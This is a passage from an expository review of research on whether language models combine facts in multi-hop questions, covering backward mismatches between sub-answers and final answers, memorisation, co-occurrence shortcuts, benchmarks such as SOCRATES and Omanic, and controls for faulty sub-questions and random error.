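They also added paragraphs that Jiang and Bansal had designed to mislead word-matching systems. These had no effect on Llama-2-13B, whose F1 went from 50.3 to 51.7, or on two larger models. The models did worse when the added paragraphs formed a false trail to a wrong answer. One question asked for the seating capacity of the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. The researchers invented paragraphs saying that the team played its playoff games in another arena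 and giving that arena's capacity. A model that follows the two steps but overlooks the word "home" will give the wrong capacity. False trails like this lowered Llama-2-13B's F1 from 45.8 to 33.8 and GPT-3.5's from 77.2 to 52.7. GPT-4 lost 14 points when there were four false paragraphs. For most of the language models, including Llama-2-13B, two paragraphs that formed a complete false trail lowered F1 more than two unconnected ones. These models seem to have been following links between paragraphs, though carelessly, so simple word matching is a poor explanation for their backward mismatches.

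A stronger model can have more mismatches. In *MoreHopQA*, Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues (2024) found them on 28.7% of questions for GPT-4 and 19.3% for the smaller Llama 3 70B. They concluded that GPT-4 "heavily relies on shortcut reasoning".

Their dataset adds a step to existing two-hop questions. For instance, "What is the date of birth of the father of Louis XIV?" becomes a question about the date three weeks after that. The 28.7% is the share of all questions for which GPT-4 answered the original two-hop question, without the added step, correctly but answered at least one of its two parts wrongly. The models received the two paragraphs they needed, with no distractors, and could write out their reasoning. Since GPT-4 answered 88.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, its backward mismatch rate was about 32%, compared with about 22% for Llama 3 70B.

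The conclusion about GPT-4 is open to doubt because Schnitzler and colleagues ran it on only 150 questions to save money, while Llama 3 70B answered all 1,118. The 28.7% therefore represents 43 questions and has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way.

The other reason is exact matching. GPT-4 answered 90% of the second sub-questions correctly but only 72.7% of the first ones, so at least 28 of the 43 mismatches must involve a first sub-answer that the researchers marked wrong. Its F1 on the first sub-questions was 84.0, about 11 points higher than its exact-match score, while the difference on the second sub-questions was only 2 points. Many of the first answers marked wrong must therefore have shared words with the reference. For example, the reference for one first sub-question is "Mervyn Tuchet, 2nd Earl of Castlehaven", and an answer without the title would be marked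 wrong. It is unknown how many of the 43 mismatches would remain under a more lenient rule.

*Cofca* (2024) includes a smaller check of GPT-4 on four-hop questions. Of 20 correct final answers, about 4 came with wrong sub-answers. This proportion is similar to Llama-2-13B's, but 20 answers are too few to establish a rate.

### When the parts are explanations

The studies described so far used questions with short factual answers. Ko and colleagues tested models on open-ended questions in mathematics and science: 91 that called for analysis, 359 about procedures and 1,121 about basic concepts. The models had no text to consult.

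The table shows how often each model did worse at one level than at the next, and the average gap in those cases, in points on GPT-4 Turbo's scale of 1 to 5.

| Model | Worse on the harder question: how often | By how many points | Worse on the simpler question: how often | By how many points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 65% | 1.1 | 37% | 1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 54% | 1.0 | 23% | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 0.9 | 23% | 1.3 |
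| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 0.9 | 16% | 1.1 |

All four models did worse on the harder question more often than on the simpler one, but the gap in scores was larger when they did worse on the simpler one (a backward discrepancy). Both kinds of discrepancy were less common in larger models of the same family. These frequencies are not comparable to the backward mismatch rates for two-hop questions, because any difference in score counts as a discrepancy. A model that scores 4 on a simple question and averages 4.5 on the harder ones above it has a backward discrepancy, though none of its answers is bad.

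In the examples of backward discrepancies that Ko and colleagues read, the model could often explain an idea but not carry out the procedure behind it. Two models explained well why continued fractions are useful for describing tangles, which are objects in knot theory, but could not correctly construct a tangle for a given number. Llama 3 70B recalled a complicated formula in one answer but failed to apply it in another. In these cases, the question classed as simpler may well be harder for a language model. A person can also understand why a method matters without being able to use it, so this mismatch is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a wrong answer about who sang a song.

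Ko and colleagues suspected that memorisation played a part, and estimated it with a measure called Min-K% probability. It takes the 20% of tokens in an answer to which the model gave the lowest probabilities, and averages their negative logarithms:

Min-K% = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token)

where the sum runs over those n least likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, while one with a probability of 0.01 contributes 4.6. Text that a model saw in training should contain few tokens that it finds unlikely, so a low value suggests memorisation.

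In all four models that Ko and colleagues plotted, the average value rose from basic concepts to procedures to analysis. They interpret this as less reliance on memory for harder questions. In the larger models, the quarter of questions with the lowest values tended towards backward discrepancies, and the group with the highest values tended towards forward ones. They conclude that memorisation may make models do worse on the simpler question, and reasoning failures may make them do worse on the harder one.

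The paper contradicts itself about which group of questions is more likely to be memorised. It first explains that higher values mean the text is less likely to have been in the training data. It then introduces the comparison by saying that questions with high values are more likely to have been there, but two paragraphs later it says that these questions rely less on memorisation. The sentence introducing the comparison is wrong, because the formula should give low values to text the model has seen. The conclusion about backward discrepancies is consistent with the formula.

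Even with that corrected, the evidence for memorisation is indirect. Ko and colleagues calculated the measure on answers the models had just written. A low value could mean that a model was repeating training text, or only that the answer was easy to phrase.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Researchers can also look for failed steps in the written reasoning of reasoning models, which are trained to produce a long chain of thought before answering. In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025) studied six such models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The models answered questions from three collections, with documents supplied. For 1,080 of the responses, human annotators compared the documents the model had used in its reasoning with those it needed. They recorded whether the model took too few hops, too many or the right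 number, and whether the hops were correct.

On the easiest collection, most models wrote the right steps about 80% of the time and nearly always gave the right final answer. On MuSiQue, the hardest, the larger models wrote exactly the right steps 45% to 65% of the time but gave the right final answer more often. The difference was greatest for DeepSeek-R1.

Most of this difference probably comes from extra steps rather than missing or wrong ones. The most common fault was taking too many hops, and a response that contains every necessary step but then continues to another document does not count as fully correct. Responses that combined too few hops with wrong ones rarely reached the right answer. Yadav and colleagues found that Claude sometimes skipped a step on comparison questions and still answered correctly, which they attribute to shortcuts. But the model may have taken the missing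 step without writing it down, and the researchers did not ask the sub-questions separately to find out whether it knew the fact.

In 2026, Meng and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, Tang and colleagues' sub-questions separately, supplying only the two necessary documents. When everything was in English, the model failed at least one sub-question for about 12% of the composed questions it answered correctly. It failed only the first for 7%, only the second for 2%, and both for 3%. Tang and colleagues' rates were at least three times as high, but they tested different models, and Meng and colleagues had first removed every question that the models could answer from just one of the documents, which removed many opportunities for shortcuts.

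The rate rose when the documents were translated into different languages. For questions in Chinese with at least one document in another language, the model failed only the first sub-question in 33% of the cases where it answered the whole question correctly. The figure was 25% for Arabic and 12% for English.

Meng and colleagues tested whether the model had ignored the first document in these cases by removing that document's words and measuring how far the probability of the correct answer fell. The first document accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect, and usually for a larger share than when all three answers were right. The model could therefore answer the question about the first document wrongly and still have used it. This result is partly due to the choice of questions, because the researchers had kept only those that required both documents. The test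 also doesn't show whether the model identified the bridge entity without stating it or used some other clue in the text. In the multilingual tests, the model may also have found the right name but written it in the wrong language when asked for it.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) describes cases in which a model answers a question correctly when asked directly but fails when given the correct sub-questions to work through. The paper treats these cases as possible shortcuts, since the model could not supply the intermediate facts when asked for them.

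The most recent models with published sub-question results are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 967 four-hop questions, apparently without any supporting text. One question asks which political party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded *n* years before 1968, where *n* is the number of ways to choose 3 people from 7. The model has to identify Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, calculate 35, and find the party founded in 1933, Fine Gael. It chooses each answer from four options.

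The three models answered 45% to 55% of the whole questions correctly without written reasoning and 71% to 73% with it. Even when they got all four sub-questions right, they answered only about 60% of the whole questions correctly without written reasoning. Forward mismatches, where the parts are right but the whole is wrong, are therefore still common when models from 2026 answer without it.

Gu and colleagues do not give a backward mismatch rate, but a rough minimum can be calculated from their averages. Even when given the correct answers to the earlier steps, the models got the last sub-question wrong about 28% of the time, so they can have answered all four sub-questions correctly on at most 72 questions in 100. They would answer the whole question correctly on about 60% of those, or 43. They answered about 50 in 100 correctly overall, so at least 7 of those 50 correct answers, or about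 one in seven, came with a wrong sub-answer. Random guessing among four options would also produce 7 correct answers on the remaining 28 questions, so luck alone could explain this minimum, though the true rate could be much higher.

No one seems to have published a backward mismatch rate for these three models or any newer frontier model. Gu and colleagues released their questions and sub-questions, so other researchers could measure the rate, preferably without the multiple-choice options.

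## Can the answers disagree without any shortcut?

A model that correctly names Lula as the mother of the singer of "Superstition" but names the wrong singer seems to have taken a shortcut. This conclusion depends on assuming that the sub-questions are the steps a model would need, that a wrong sub-answer means the model lacks the fact, and that there is no other sound way to reach the answer. Any of these assumptions can be false, and occasional slips alone can produce a noticeable number of mismatches.

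*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* treats such mismatches as possible shortcuts. The researchers checked every set of sub-questions by hand, but those checks support only the assumption about the steps.

### Faulty, ambiguous and incomplete sub-questions

One question Jiang and colleagues used was "Who was the leader of France from 1979 until 2012?" The expected answer is Nicolas Sarkozy, who became president only in 2007. The second sub-question asks whether Sarkozy or François Hollande took office after 1979. Both did, but the answer key accepts only Sarkozy, so a model that correctly names both men is marked wrong. If it then picks Sarkozy as the best fit for the whole question, its final answer is marked right, which creates a mismatch with the sub-answer.

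Their question about the stadium of the team that won the 2006 NFC championship is ambiguous. The Seattle Seahawks, the expected team, won the championship game played in January 2006, but the Chicago Bears won the championship for the 2006 season. A model could read the date one way in the whole question and the other way in the sub-question. (The Indianapolis Colts, the answer one model gave, are wrong on either reading.)

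The composed question can also contain a clue that the sub-question lacks. Here the composed question includes the words "which stadium", but the second sub-question is only "Where do the Seattle Seahawks play?" "Seattle" is a reasonable answer to the sub-question, but the expected answer is CenturyLink Field.

*Decomposed Prompting* reports some evidence that missing context matters. When GPT-5.1 was given all the sub-questions together, its final accuracy was between 1.2 points lower and 3.2 points higher than when it answered the whole question directly. When it was given them one at a time, without the original question, its accuracy fell on five of the six question sets, by 3.0 to 7.8 points. Lost context is one explanation for the difference. Another is that a model given all the sub-questions at once can fit its intermediate answers to a final answer it already has.

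### Facts that a model has but does not recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wrong answers come from missing facts. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave models the text of each article, cut off just before the name that completed the fact. If a model could supply the name, they counted the fact as stored. They then asked about the fact without the text, using two wordings that followed the order of the original sentence and two that reversed it. They counted the fact as known only if the model usually answered all four correctly.

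Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they had to answer immediately. This test is harder than a single sub-question because it requires four correct answers. But even on questions in the original order, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had stored. The article text may have helped the models guess some names, although the researchers chose facts that were hard to guess.

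The problem was worse for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited. Of those stored facts, it recalled 63.3% from the least visited pages and 84.6% from the most visited. A wrong sub-answer about an obscure singer is therefore weak evidence that the model never learned who sang the song. The extra words in a composed question might help the model recall a fact, as the article text did.

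Rewording a question can change the answer too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on questions reworded without changing their meaning. GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% of a set of short factual questions correctly in their original wording, and 38.4% when scored on its most common result across the different wordings. The two results differed for 13.9% of the questions, for example changing from right to wrong, but the gains and losses cancelled out. Across all models and question sets, such changes affected up to 23% of questions. Human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of the reworded questions they checked asked exactly the same thing, so changes in meaning probably explain only a small part of these differences.

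Rigid marking partly explains some earlier reports that models are sensitive to wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma 2, a small Google model, with 12 versions of the instructions for a science test. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points under rigid automatic scoring, but only 0.5 when another language model judged the answers. Human graders also checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 short factual questions, and for 88% of the questions their verdict was the same under all 12 versions. These versions changed only the instructions, not the question, so they are a weaker test than rewriting a sub-question.

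Instructions can still affect some models' answers. In *PROOF* (2026), a prompt version that called for conciseness lowered one small model's measured accuracy by 26.5 points and raised another's by 14.8, with the same facts and answer options. Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical comparisons, but they compared overall score distributions, which could miss changes on individual questions that cancel out.

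The order in which a fact is stated matters more consistently. A model that learns "A is B" in training often cannot answer questions that require "B is A". *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this by training GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Given the description, the model produced the right name 96.7% of the time after training on sentences in this order, but almost never after training on sentences that put the name first. The model has trouble recalling what it learned in training, since it can reverse a sentence that is in its prompt.

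They also asked GPT-4 to name a parent of each of 1,000 celebrities, and it answered correctly 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents it had correctly named and asked for the child, it succeeded only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Some of the failures may have been refusals to discuss private individuals, which would also count as wrong sub-answers. But older Llama models that had not been trained to refuse showed the same pattern.

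*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the problem to word order in the training text. Models in its experiments had learned how the two directions of a relation were connected, and training on both orders made their accuracy in the two directions nearly equal. Newer models still have a milder form of the problem. When Calderon and colleagues asked GPT-5 about its stored facts in reverse, it recalled 74% of them, 9 points less than in the original order. The difference fell to 2 points when it reasoned first. In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models could pick out answers that they failed to produce.

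The answers can disagree without a shortcut if the model can recall a fact in only one direction. Suppose the question is "Which star of *Top Gun* is the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer?" A model could think of Tom Cruise because of the film, recall his mother's name and confirm that it matches. It would have used both facts, yet it might still fail the sub-question "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?"

### Other sound routes

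Some questions contain more information than is needed to answer them. One in Jiang and colleagues' data asks which team Reggie Bush was on in 2011 that won Super Bowl XLIV. The New Orleans Saints won that game, so a model can answer without knowing anything about Bush. The first sub-question asks for Bush's teams in 2011, and the answer key requires both the Saints and the Miami Dolphins.

This route is a shortcut in that it skips a step the question writer intended, but the reasoning is sound if the question has an answer. It involves neither a memorised final answer nor a lucky guess. Yadav and colleagues also use "short-cut" whenever a model reaches the right answer through correct steps but takes fewer of them than the reference solution.

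Many HotpotQA questions had unnecessary steps, though Tang and colleagues removed such questions from their sample. According to *Generating Followup Questions for Interpretable Multi-hop Question Answering* (2020), Min and colleagues found that only 27% of the dataset's questions required multi-hop reasoning. In the others, some of the evidence was redundant or unnecessary, or the distracting paragraphs were too weak.

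A model can also work by elimination. Another question from Jiang and colleagues is which of Hitler's parents died after 3 January 1903. His father, Alois, died on that day, so the answer has to be his mother, Klara. If a researcher used each parent's date of death as a sub-question, the model might get Klara's date wrong but still answer the main question correctly, because it only needed Alois's.

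Sometimes a model takes every intended step, makes a mistake in one of them and still gets the right answer. The mistake can be an incomplete list, as with the leaders of France in 2012, or a slightly wrong date. A model that gives Scarlett Johansson's birth year as 1985 instead of 1984 will still correctly name Ronald Reagan as the US president in the year she was born.

### Mismatches from random errors

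Suppose a model knows both facts behind every composed question it answers correctly, but answers each separate sub-question wrongly 5% of the time. The chance that it gets both right is 0.95 × 0.95, so the backward mismatch rate is

1 − 0.95² = 9.75%

For an error rate e and n sub-questions, the formula is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ:

| Error rate per sub-question | Number of sub-questions | Backward mismatch rate |
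|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 9.75% |
| 10% | 2 | 19% |
| 5% | 3 | 14.3% |

None of these mismatches involves a shortcut. The formula assumes that errors on the sub-questions are independent and equally common whether the model gets the composed question right or wrong.

If the error rate on each of the two sub-questions is 5%, the mismatch rate is 9.75% when the errors are independent, 5% when they always occur together, and 10% when they never do. A link between sub-question errors and errors on the composed question can change the rate more. A model that struggles to recall a fact may get both the sub-question and the composed question wrong, and the mismatch rate excludes such cases because it counts only correct composed answers. If the error rate on each sub-question in the remaining cases is 2.5%, and the errors are independent, the mismatch rate is 4.9%. If every sub-question error comes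 with a wrong composed answer, the mismatch rate is zero.

An error rate of about 6% could produce Gemma 3 27B's 12% mismatch rate in English. Tang and colleagues' systems would need error rates of 21% to 29% to produce the mismatch rates of 38% to 49% found under lenient marking. Occasional slips seem unlikely to explain error rates that high.

### Controls

Researchers can test for most of these explanations:

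| Possible cause of the mismatch | Control |
|---|---|
| Faulty or ambiguous sub-question | Have people check the sub-questions and their answers |
| Failure to recall a known fact | Use several wordings, the reverse order and multiple choice |
| Random error | Ask the same question repeatedly |
| Different form of the right name | Match names leniently |
| Unnecessary condition | Remove the condition and ask the whole question again |
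| Wrong sub-answer that still leads to the right answer | Put the model's own sub-answer into the next question |

Human checkers can miss ambiguities. *Decomposed Prompting* illustrates its method with the question "Which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital city?" The answer is Germany if the founding members are the six countries that started the European Communities in the 1950s, but Denmark if they are the twelve that signed the treaty creating the Union in 1992.

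A test that uses several wordings needs a rule for how many the model has to get right. Faghih and colleagues found that counting a question as known if any wording produced the right answer sometimes added about 30 percentage points to a model's score. More attempts also give the model more chances to guess correctly. With four answer options and five independent guesses, it would be right at least once 76% of the time. The whole question should therefore get as many attempts as the sub-questions.

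Repetition helps only with errors that vary from one attempt to the next. If each attempt has its own 5% chance of error, taking the majority answer from three attempts reduces the mismatch rate from 9.75% to 1.4%. If the model always fails on the same 5% of sub-questions, repetition doesn't change the rate. Repetition also helps little when the software always picks the most probable token, because the answer will hardly change. Faghih and colleagues used this setting, and rewording still changed the answers.

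Asking a model the same question repeatedly also shows how much its answers vary by chance. *Compared to What?* (2026) tests whether changing a medical prompt really changes a model's answers. The researchers collect ten answers to the original prompt and ten to the changed one, then repeatedly shuffle all 20 into two new groups to see how often chance alone produces as large a difference. The effect must also exceed the variation that ordinary rewording causes. Some effects exceeded the random variation but not the effect of rewording. For sub-questions, a researcher could measure how often answers to the same question vary and calculate the mismatch rate to expect from that variation alone.

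Even lenient matching can reject an acceptable answer. Tang and colleagues give "the company Mondelez International" as an acceptable answer where the reference is "Mondelez International, Inc.", but their looser rule would reject it because the word overlap is below 0.8 and neither phrase contains the other. A language model acting as judge can handle such cases, and Hua and colleagues found that its judgments closely matched those of human graders.

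Most of the mismatches that Tang and colleagues found remained after human checking and looser marking. Their systems also had the necessary text, so they did not have to recall the facts. One answer named the wrong film, *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*, even though the corrected sub-question was clear. The systems might have found the right film if the sub-question had been worded differently, but this remains untested.

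For a model that answers from memory, the most convincing mismatch would persist through all of these controls. Suppose the model names Michael Jackson as the singer of "Superstition" in every wording and every attempt, and doesn't pick Stevie Wonder from a list. When asked for the mother of the singer it named, it answers "Katherine", but when asked for the mother of the singer of "Superstition", it still reliably answers "Lula". A shortcut is then the best explanation, though the model could have stored the singer's name in a form it couldn't retrieve for any of the sub-questions.

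## Can all the answers agree while the final one is memorised?

If a model has stored who sang "Superstition", who his mother was, and a direct link from the song to her name, Lula, all three of its answers will be correct whether it combines the two facts or uses the link. Rewording or repeating the sub-questions won't reveal the link, because the model has stored both facts.

Memorised final answers also improve agreement scores. If a model memorises the answers to composed questions it used to fail, its compositionality gap shrinks, just as it would if the model had become better at combining facts. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to consider the model's training text or choose questions whose answers it is unlikely to have memorised.

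### Two kinds of association

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, studied how models complete single facts such as "Barack Obama was born in ...". A model might pick the place that appears most often alongside Obama in its training text, regardless of what the sentence says about him. In their example that place is Chicago, which is wrong. Or it might pick the place that most often follows "was born in", even if the text is usually about other people.

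The same two habits can produce the answer to a two-hop question, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A subject-object shortcut goes from Johansson to the United States, because she is American and texts about her often mention the country. A relation-object shortcut goes from the Summer Olympics to the United States, the most frequent host. Both shortcuts give the right answer, as does working out the year first.

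A different person separates the three routes. The singer Adele is British and was born in 1988, the year of the Seoul Games:

| How the model answers | Johansson, born 1984 | Adele, born 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Combines the two facts | United States | South Korea |
| Subject-object shortcut | United States | United Kingdom |
| Relation-object shortcut | United States | United States |

Researchers can detect a relation-object shortcut by hiding the person's name and checking whether the answer stays the same. Hiding the name also removes any subject-object shortcut, so to detect that kind, researchers need some idea of which names appeared together in the training data.

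Such pairs are common in the questions that researchers use. In *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched Wikipedia for text that mentions both the head entity and the answer for 3,000 questions with two to four hops, and found such text for more than two thirds of them. One question asks for the citizenship of Twitter's chief executive, and a model could answer "United States" because Twitter is an American company, without knowing who runs it. Another asks where the maker of Fanta has its headquarters. The reported count for Fanta and the answer, Atlanta, is 25,834, which seems far too high. The search may have matched "Fanta" inside words such as "Fantasy".

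A co-occurrence count of zero doesn't rule out a shortcut either. Ju and colleagues expect no shortcut for a question asking for the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country of citizenship, because Rivers and the answer, Donald Trump, never appear together in Wikipedia. But a model asked for a head of state might well guess Trump without knowing who Rivers is. A test without shortcuts has to deal with the answer's association with "head of state" as well as with Rivers.

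### How SOCRATES removes shortcuts

Yang, Kassner and colleagues designed a question set called SOCRATES for this purpose. They released it in 2024 and published the work in 2025.

They first looked for pairs of relations where people rarely have a reason to mention the first and last entities together. They also removed cases where part of a name reveals the answer, as "University of Florida" would in a question about a state.

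Next, the researchers dropped every question whose head entity and answer entity appeared together in a collection of 4.8 billion documents. They used this collection as a stand-in for training text, which most companies do not publish. The rule is strict enough to exclude the Johansson question, because many pages mention both her and the United States. The finished set has 7,232 cases.

The remaining steps depend on each model's answers. To detect guessing, the researchers gave the model ablated prompts, versions of the question with necessary information removed. For the Johansson question, they could ask the model to complete "The Summer Olympics were hosted in the country of". If the model still gives the expected answer, it may have guessed on the full question too, so they excluded that case. They also told the models to answer immediately and excluded answers that spelled out the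 steps, such as "1984, so the United States".

The score, called latent composability, is calculated from the questions that remain. Suppose a model gets both parts right for 100 questions and the whole right for 30 of them. If it could have guessed 15 of those 30 and it spelled out the steps for another 5, the researchers remove those 20. That leaves 10 correct answers out of 80, so the score is 12.5% instead of 30%.

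Some of the excluded answers may have come from real reasoning. A model that can guess "United States" from the mention of the Olympics may also have worked out Johansson's birth year. The procedure discards such cases so that the remaining successes are easier to interpret.

### What the 41 models scored

Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested 41 models. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models in 2024, had a latent composability of 7.6%, but it answered 92.8% correctly when it could write out its steps. So it could interpret the questions and use the facts, but could rarely combine them without writing out its steps.

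Scores depended heavily on the type of bridge entity. The best models reached about 80% or more when the bridge was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year, as in the Johansson question. Most SOCRATES questions have a year as the bridge, so the overall score mainly reflects how models do with years. A model that scores 80% with countries and 6% with years would score 43% on a set divided equally between the two, but only about 7.5% on a set with 98% year questions. GPT-4o's 7.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often it could combine two facts in general.

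It is unclear why countries are so much easier. One possibility is that models get more practice at using a country as an intermediate step, because people often write about the language, currency or capital of the country where something is. Few people write about what else happened in the year an actress was born. Another possibility is that the first step is easier. Elazar and colleagues mention that a model could sensibly guess an Italian birthplace for Enrico Fermi from his name, and names are not as good a guide to birth years. A model that guessed the country would still have to take the second step, so the guess would not let it skip the bridge.

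When the researchers left shortcuts in, scores were about three times higher. They found that 85.3% of the questions in an earlier test set were open to shortcuts. Earlier studies that used such questions probably overestimated models' ability.

Shortcuts may account for less than two thirds of the correct answers in the unfiltered test. Removing entities that appear together also tends to remove famous ones, and Calderon and colleagues found that models recall obscure facts less reliably even when they have stored them. Asking only about facts that the model can recall in a sub-question reduces this problem, but recalling a fact silently halfway through another question may be harder. Comparing equally famous entities that do and don't appear together would give a better estimate of how much the shortcuts contributed.

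Yang, Kassner and colleagues also studied how the ability develops during training, using published checkpoints of the open model OLMo, which are copies saved at different points in its training. OLMo usually learned the single facts before it could answer the composed question. We would expect this order if the model builds the composed answer from the parts, whereas a memorised answer could appear before either part. But single facts appear in more documents than their combinations do, so a model that memorised everything would probably learn them first as well.

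These results cover models from 2024 and earlier. The blog post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports accuracy of up to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro on two-hop questions, many of which have a number as the intermediate answer.

### Models trained on text the researchers wrote

Researchers who train a small model from scratch know exactly what was in its training data. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people. Each person has six attributes, including a birthday and a birth city, as well as one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask where someone's friend was born.

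The researchers divided the people into two groups of 50,000, with friends and enemies always in the same group. The training text included ordinary biographies of everyone, in five wordings. For one group, the exposed people, it also included composed facts in up to four formats. An implicit sentence leaves out the bridge entity ("Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford"), while an explicit sentence names it ("Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford"). The other two formats gave the same information in database notation.

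After this training, the researchers taught the models to answer two-hop questions about three quarters of the exposed people. They then tested them on the remaining exposed people and on the unexposed group. The main results for GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, were:

| Composed text about exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
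| none | 1% | 1% |
| explicit sentences | 2% | 2% |
| implicit sentences | 54% | 1% |
| implicit database notation | 71% | 1% |
| all four formats | 76% | 1% |

Missing facts do not explain the model's failure on unexposed people. Without any composed text, it answered 97% of single-fact questions about them correctly. With all four formats, it still answered 82% correctly, but its two-hop accuracy stayed at 1%. Even when it got both sub-questions right, it never got the composed question right. A model of the same size based on Llama 3's design showed the same pattern.

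Karmim and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning requires exposure to composed facts during the initial training. They add that this exposure seems to create associations with particular people rather than a general ability to combine facts. Their design supports an even simpler reading, that the 76% may consist largely of memorised answers. The training text apparently stated where Marcus Halloway's friend was born, in the sentence about Ashford, so only the test question was new. The model also answered 99% of single-fact questions about these people correctly, so for most of them all three answers would agree. The training text included no three-hop composed facts, and accuracy on three-hop questions was about 1% even for exposed people, which also supports this reading.

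One result looks like a backward mismatch. In a breakdown by type of fact, the model trained on all four formats named the right friend or enemy only 60% of the time, yet it answered 76% of the composed questions correctly. At least 16 questions in every 100 would then have a right final answer and a wrong bridge entity. That is more than a fifth of its correct answers, and a stored link would explain them. But the model got 99% of single facts right overall, which is hard to reconcile with the 60%, so the two figures may come from different runs.

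Exposure has a different effect when the tested combinations are new. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model on facts made of meaningless symbols. The training data included every individual fact, but its composed facts were built from only one group of them, the practised facts. They then tested the model on combinations absent from training, so it could not have stored a link from e1 to e3.

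The model eventually answered new combinations of practised facts perfectly. With further training, it also improved on combinations where only the second fact was practised. It stayed near chance when the second fact was unpractised, even though it had learned that fact. By analogy, a model could learn to use "Stevie Wonder's mother was Lula" as a second step from questions about his other songs, and then answer the question about "Superstition" even if that question's answer never appeared in training.

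This result narrows the conclusion of Karmim and colleagues. The person named in the question doesn't have to appear in any composed text, as long as the second fact has served as a second step before. In their experiment, the friends and enemies of unexposed people were also unexposed, so the second facts in questions about those people had never served as a second step.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to what different layers of the network learn. The lower layers identify the bridge entity, but for single facts the upper layers learn only to turn a finished result into output, not to look up another fact. When the researchers made the model run through the same layers twice (a looped transformer), it succeeded on every type of combination. But looping is not always enough. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) notes that two earlier successes with shared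 layers used about 7 and 13 composed facts for every single fact. Its own looped model failed on such combinations when there were only two or four composed facts per single fact.

All of these models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and their training text is artificial. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that naturally appear together in long documents could replace composed sentences.

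### Does co-occurrence prove that the model used a shortcut?

In that experiment, training on a sentence that contained both the head and answer entities did not always give the model a usable link between them. Explicit sentences such as "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" contain the head, bridge and answer entities, yet training on them left two-hop accuracy at 2%, probably because the model can predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane" without connecting it to Marcus Halloway. When the sentence leaves out Delia Crane, Halloway is the only person named, and the model has to learn a connection between him and the city. A filter like the one in SOCRATES would discard the questions in both cases, although the model had a usable link only in the second.

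Frequent pairs also tend to be famous, and models know famous facts better, so co-occurrence could correlate with correct composed answers without any shortcut. Elazar and colleagues point out more generally that counts in a training corpus show correlation, not causation. Testing for causation directly would mean changing the training text and retraining the model, which is too expensive for large models.

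They instead estimated the effect statistically for 32 models from the BERT family, small models that fill in missing words. They compared a subject's most frequent partner, the word that appears with it most often, with the next most frequent one, adjusting for differences in how often the pairs occurred. For BERT-base, being the subject's most frequent partner raised a word's chance of being chosen by an estimated 18.5 percentage points, and being the sentence pattern's most frequent partner raised it by 12.4 points. These estimates depend on the researchers having measured everything relevant, and they cover only single facts in older models. Still, they suggest that co-occurrence can influence a model's answers without determining most of them.

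Ju and colleagues looked for a similar effect in two-hop and longer questions, using the 2021 model GPT-J. They identified the units in the network that contributed most to each correct answer. If the model combines single facts, the composed question should rely on many of the same units as its sub-questions. The overlap was 2.9% when the head and answer entities appeared together more than ten times, and 3.4% when they appeared together less often. Shortcuts would produce lower overlap for frequent pairs, as found here, but the difference is small, and overlap is so low in both groups that it may be weak evidence of how the model answered. Their tests of edited facts provide more direct evidence of shortcuts, since outdated answers persisted more often for frequent pairs.

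Co-occurrence can also affect the sub-answers. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about 20 countries, such as that the capital of Andoria is Copperton and that Copperton is famous for its lion. One version of the training text stated each fact plainly, while the other gave it indirectly, for example by assigning colours to several cities and then saying that the capital was the green one. With either version, the model answered simple questions about the facts with 100% accuracy. On two-hop questions, such as which animal Andoria's capital is famous for, it scored 38.8% after the plain text and 92.5% after the indirect text.

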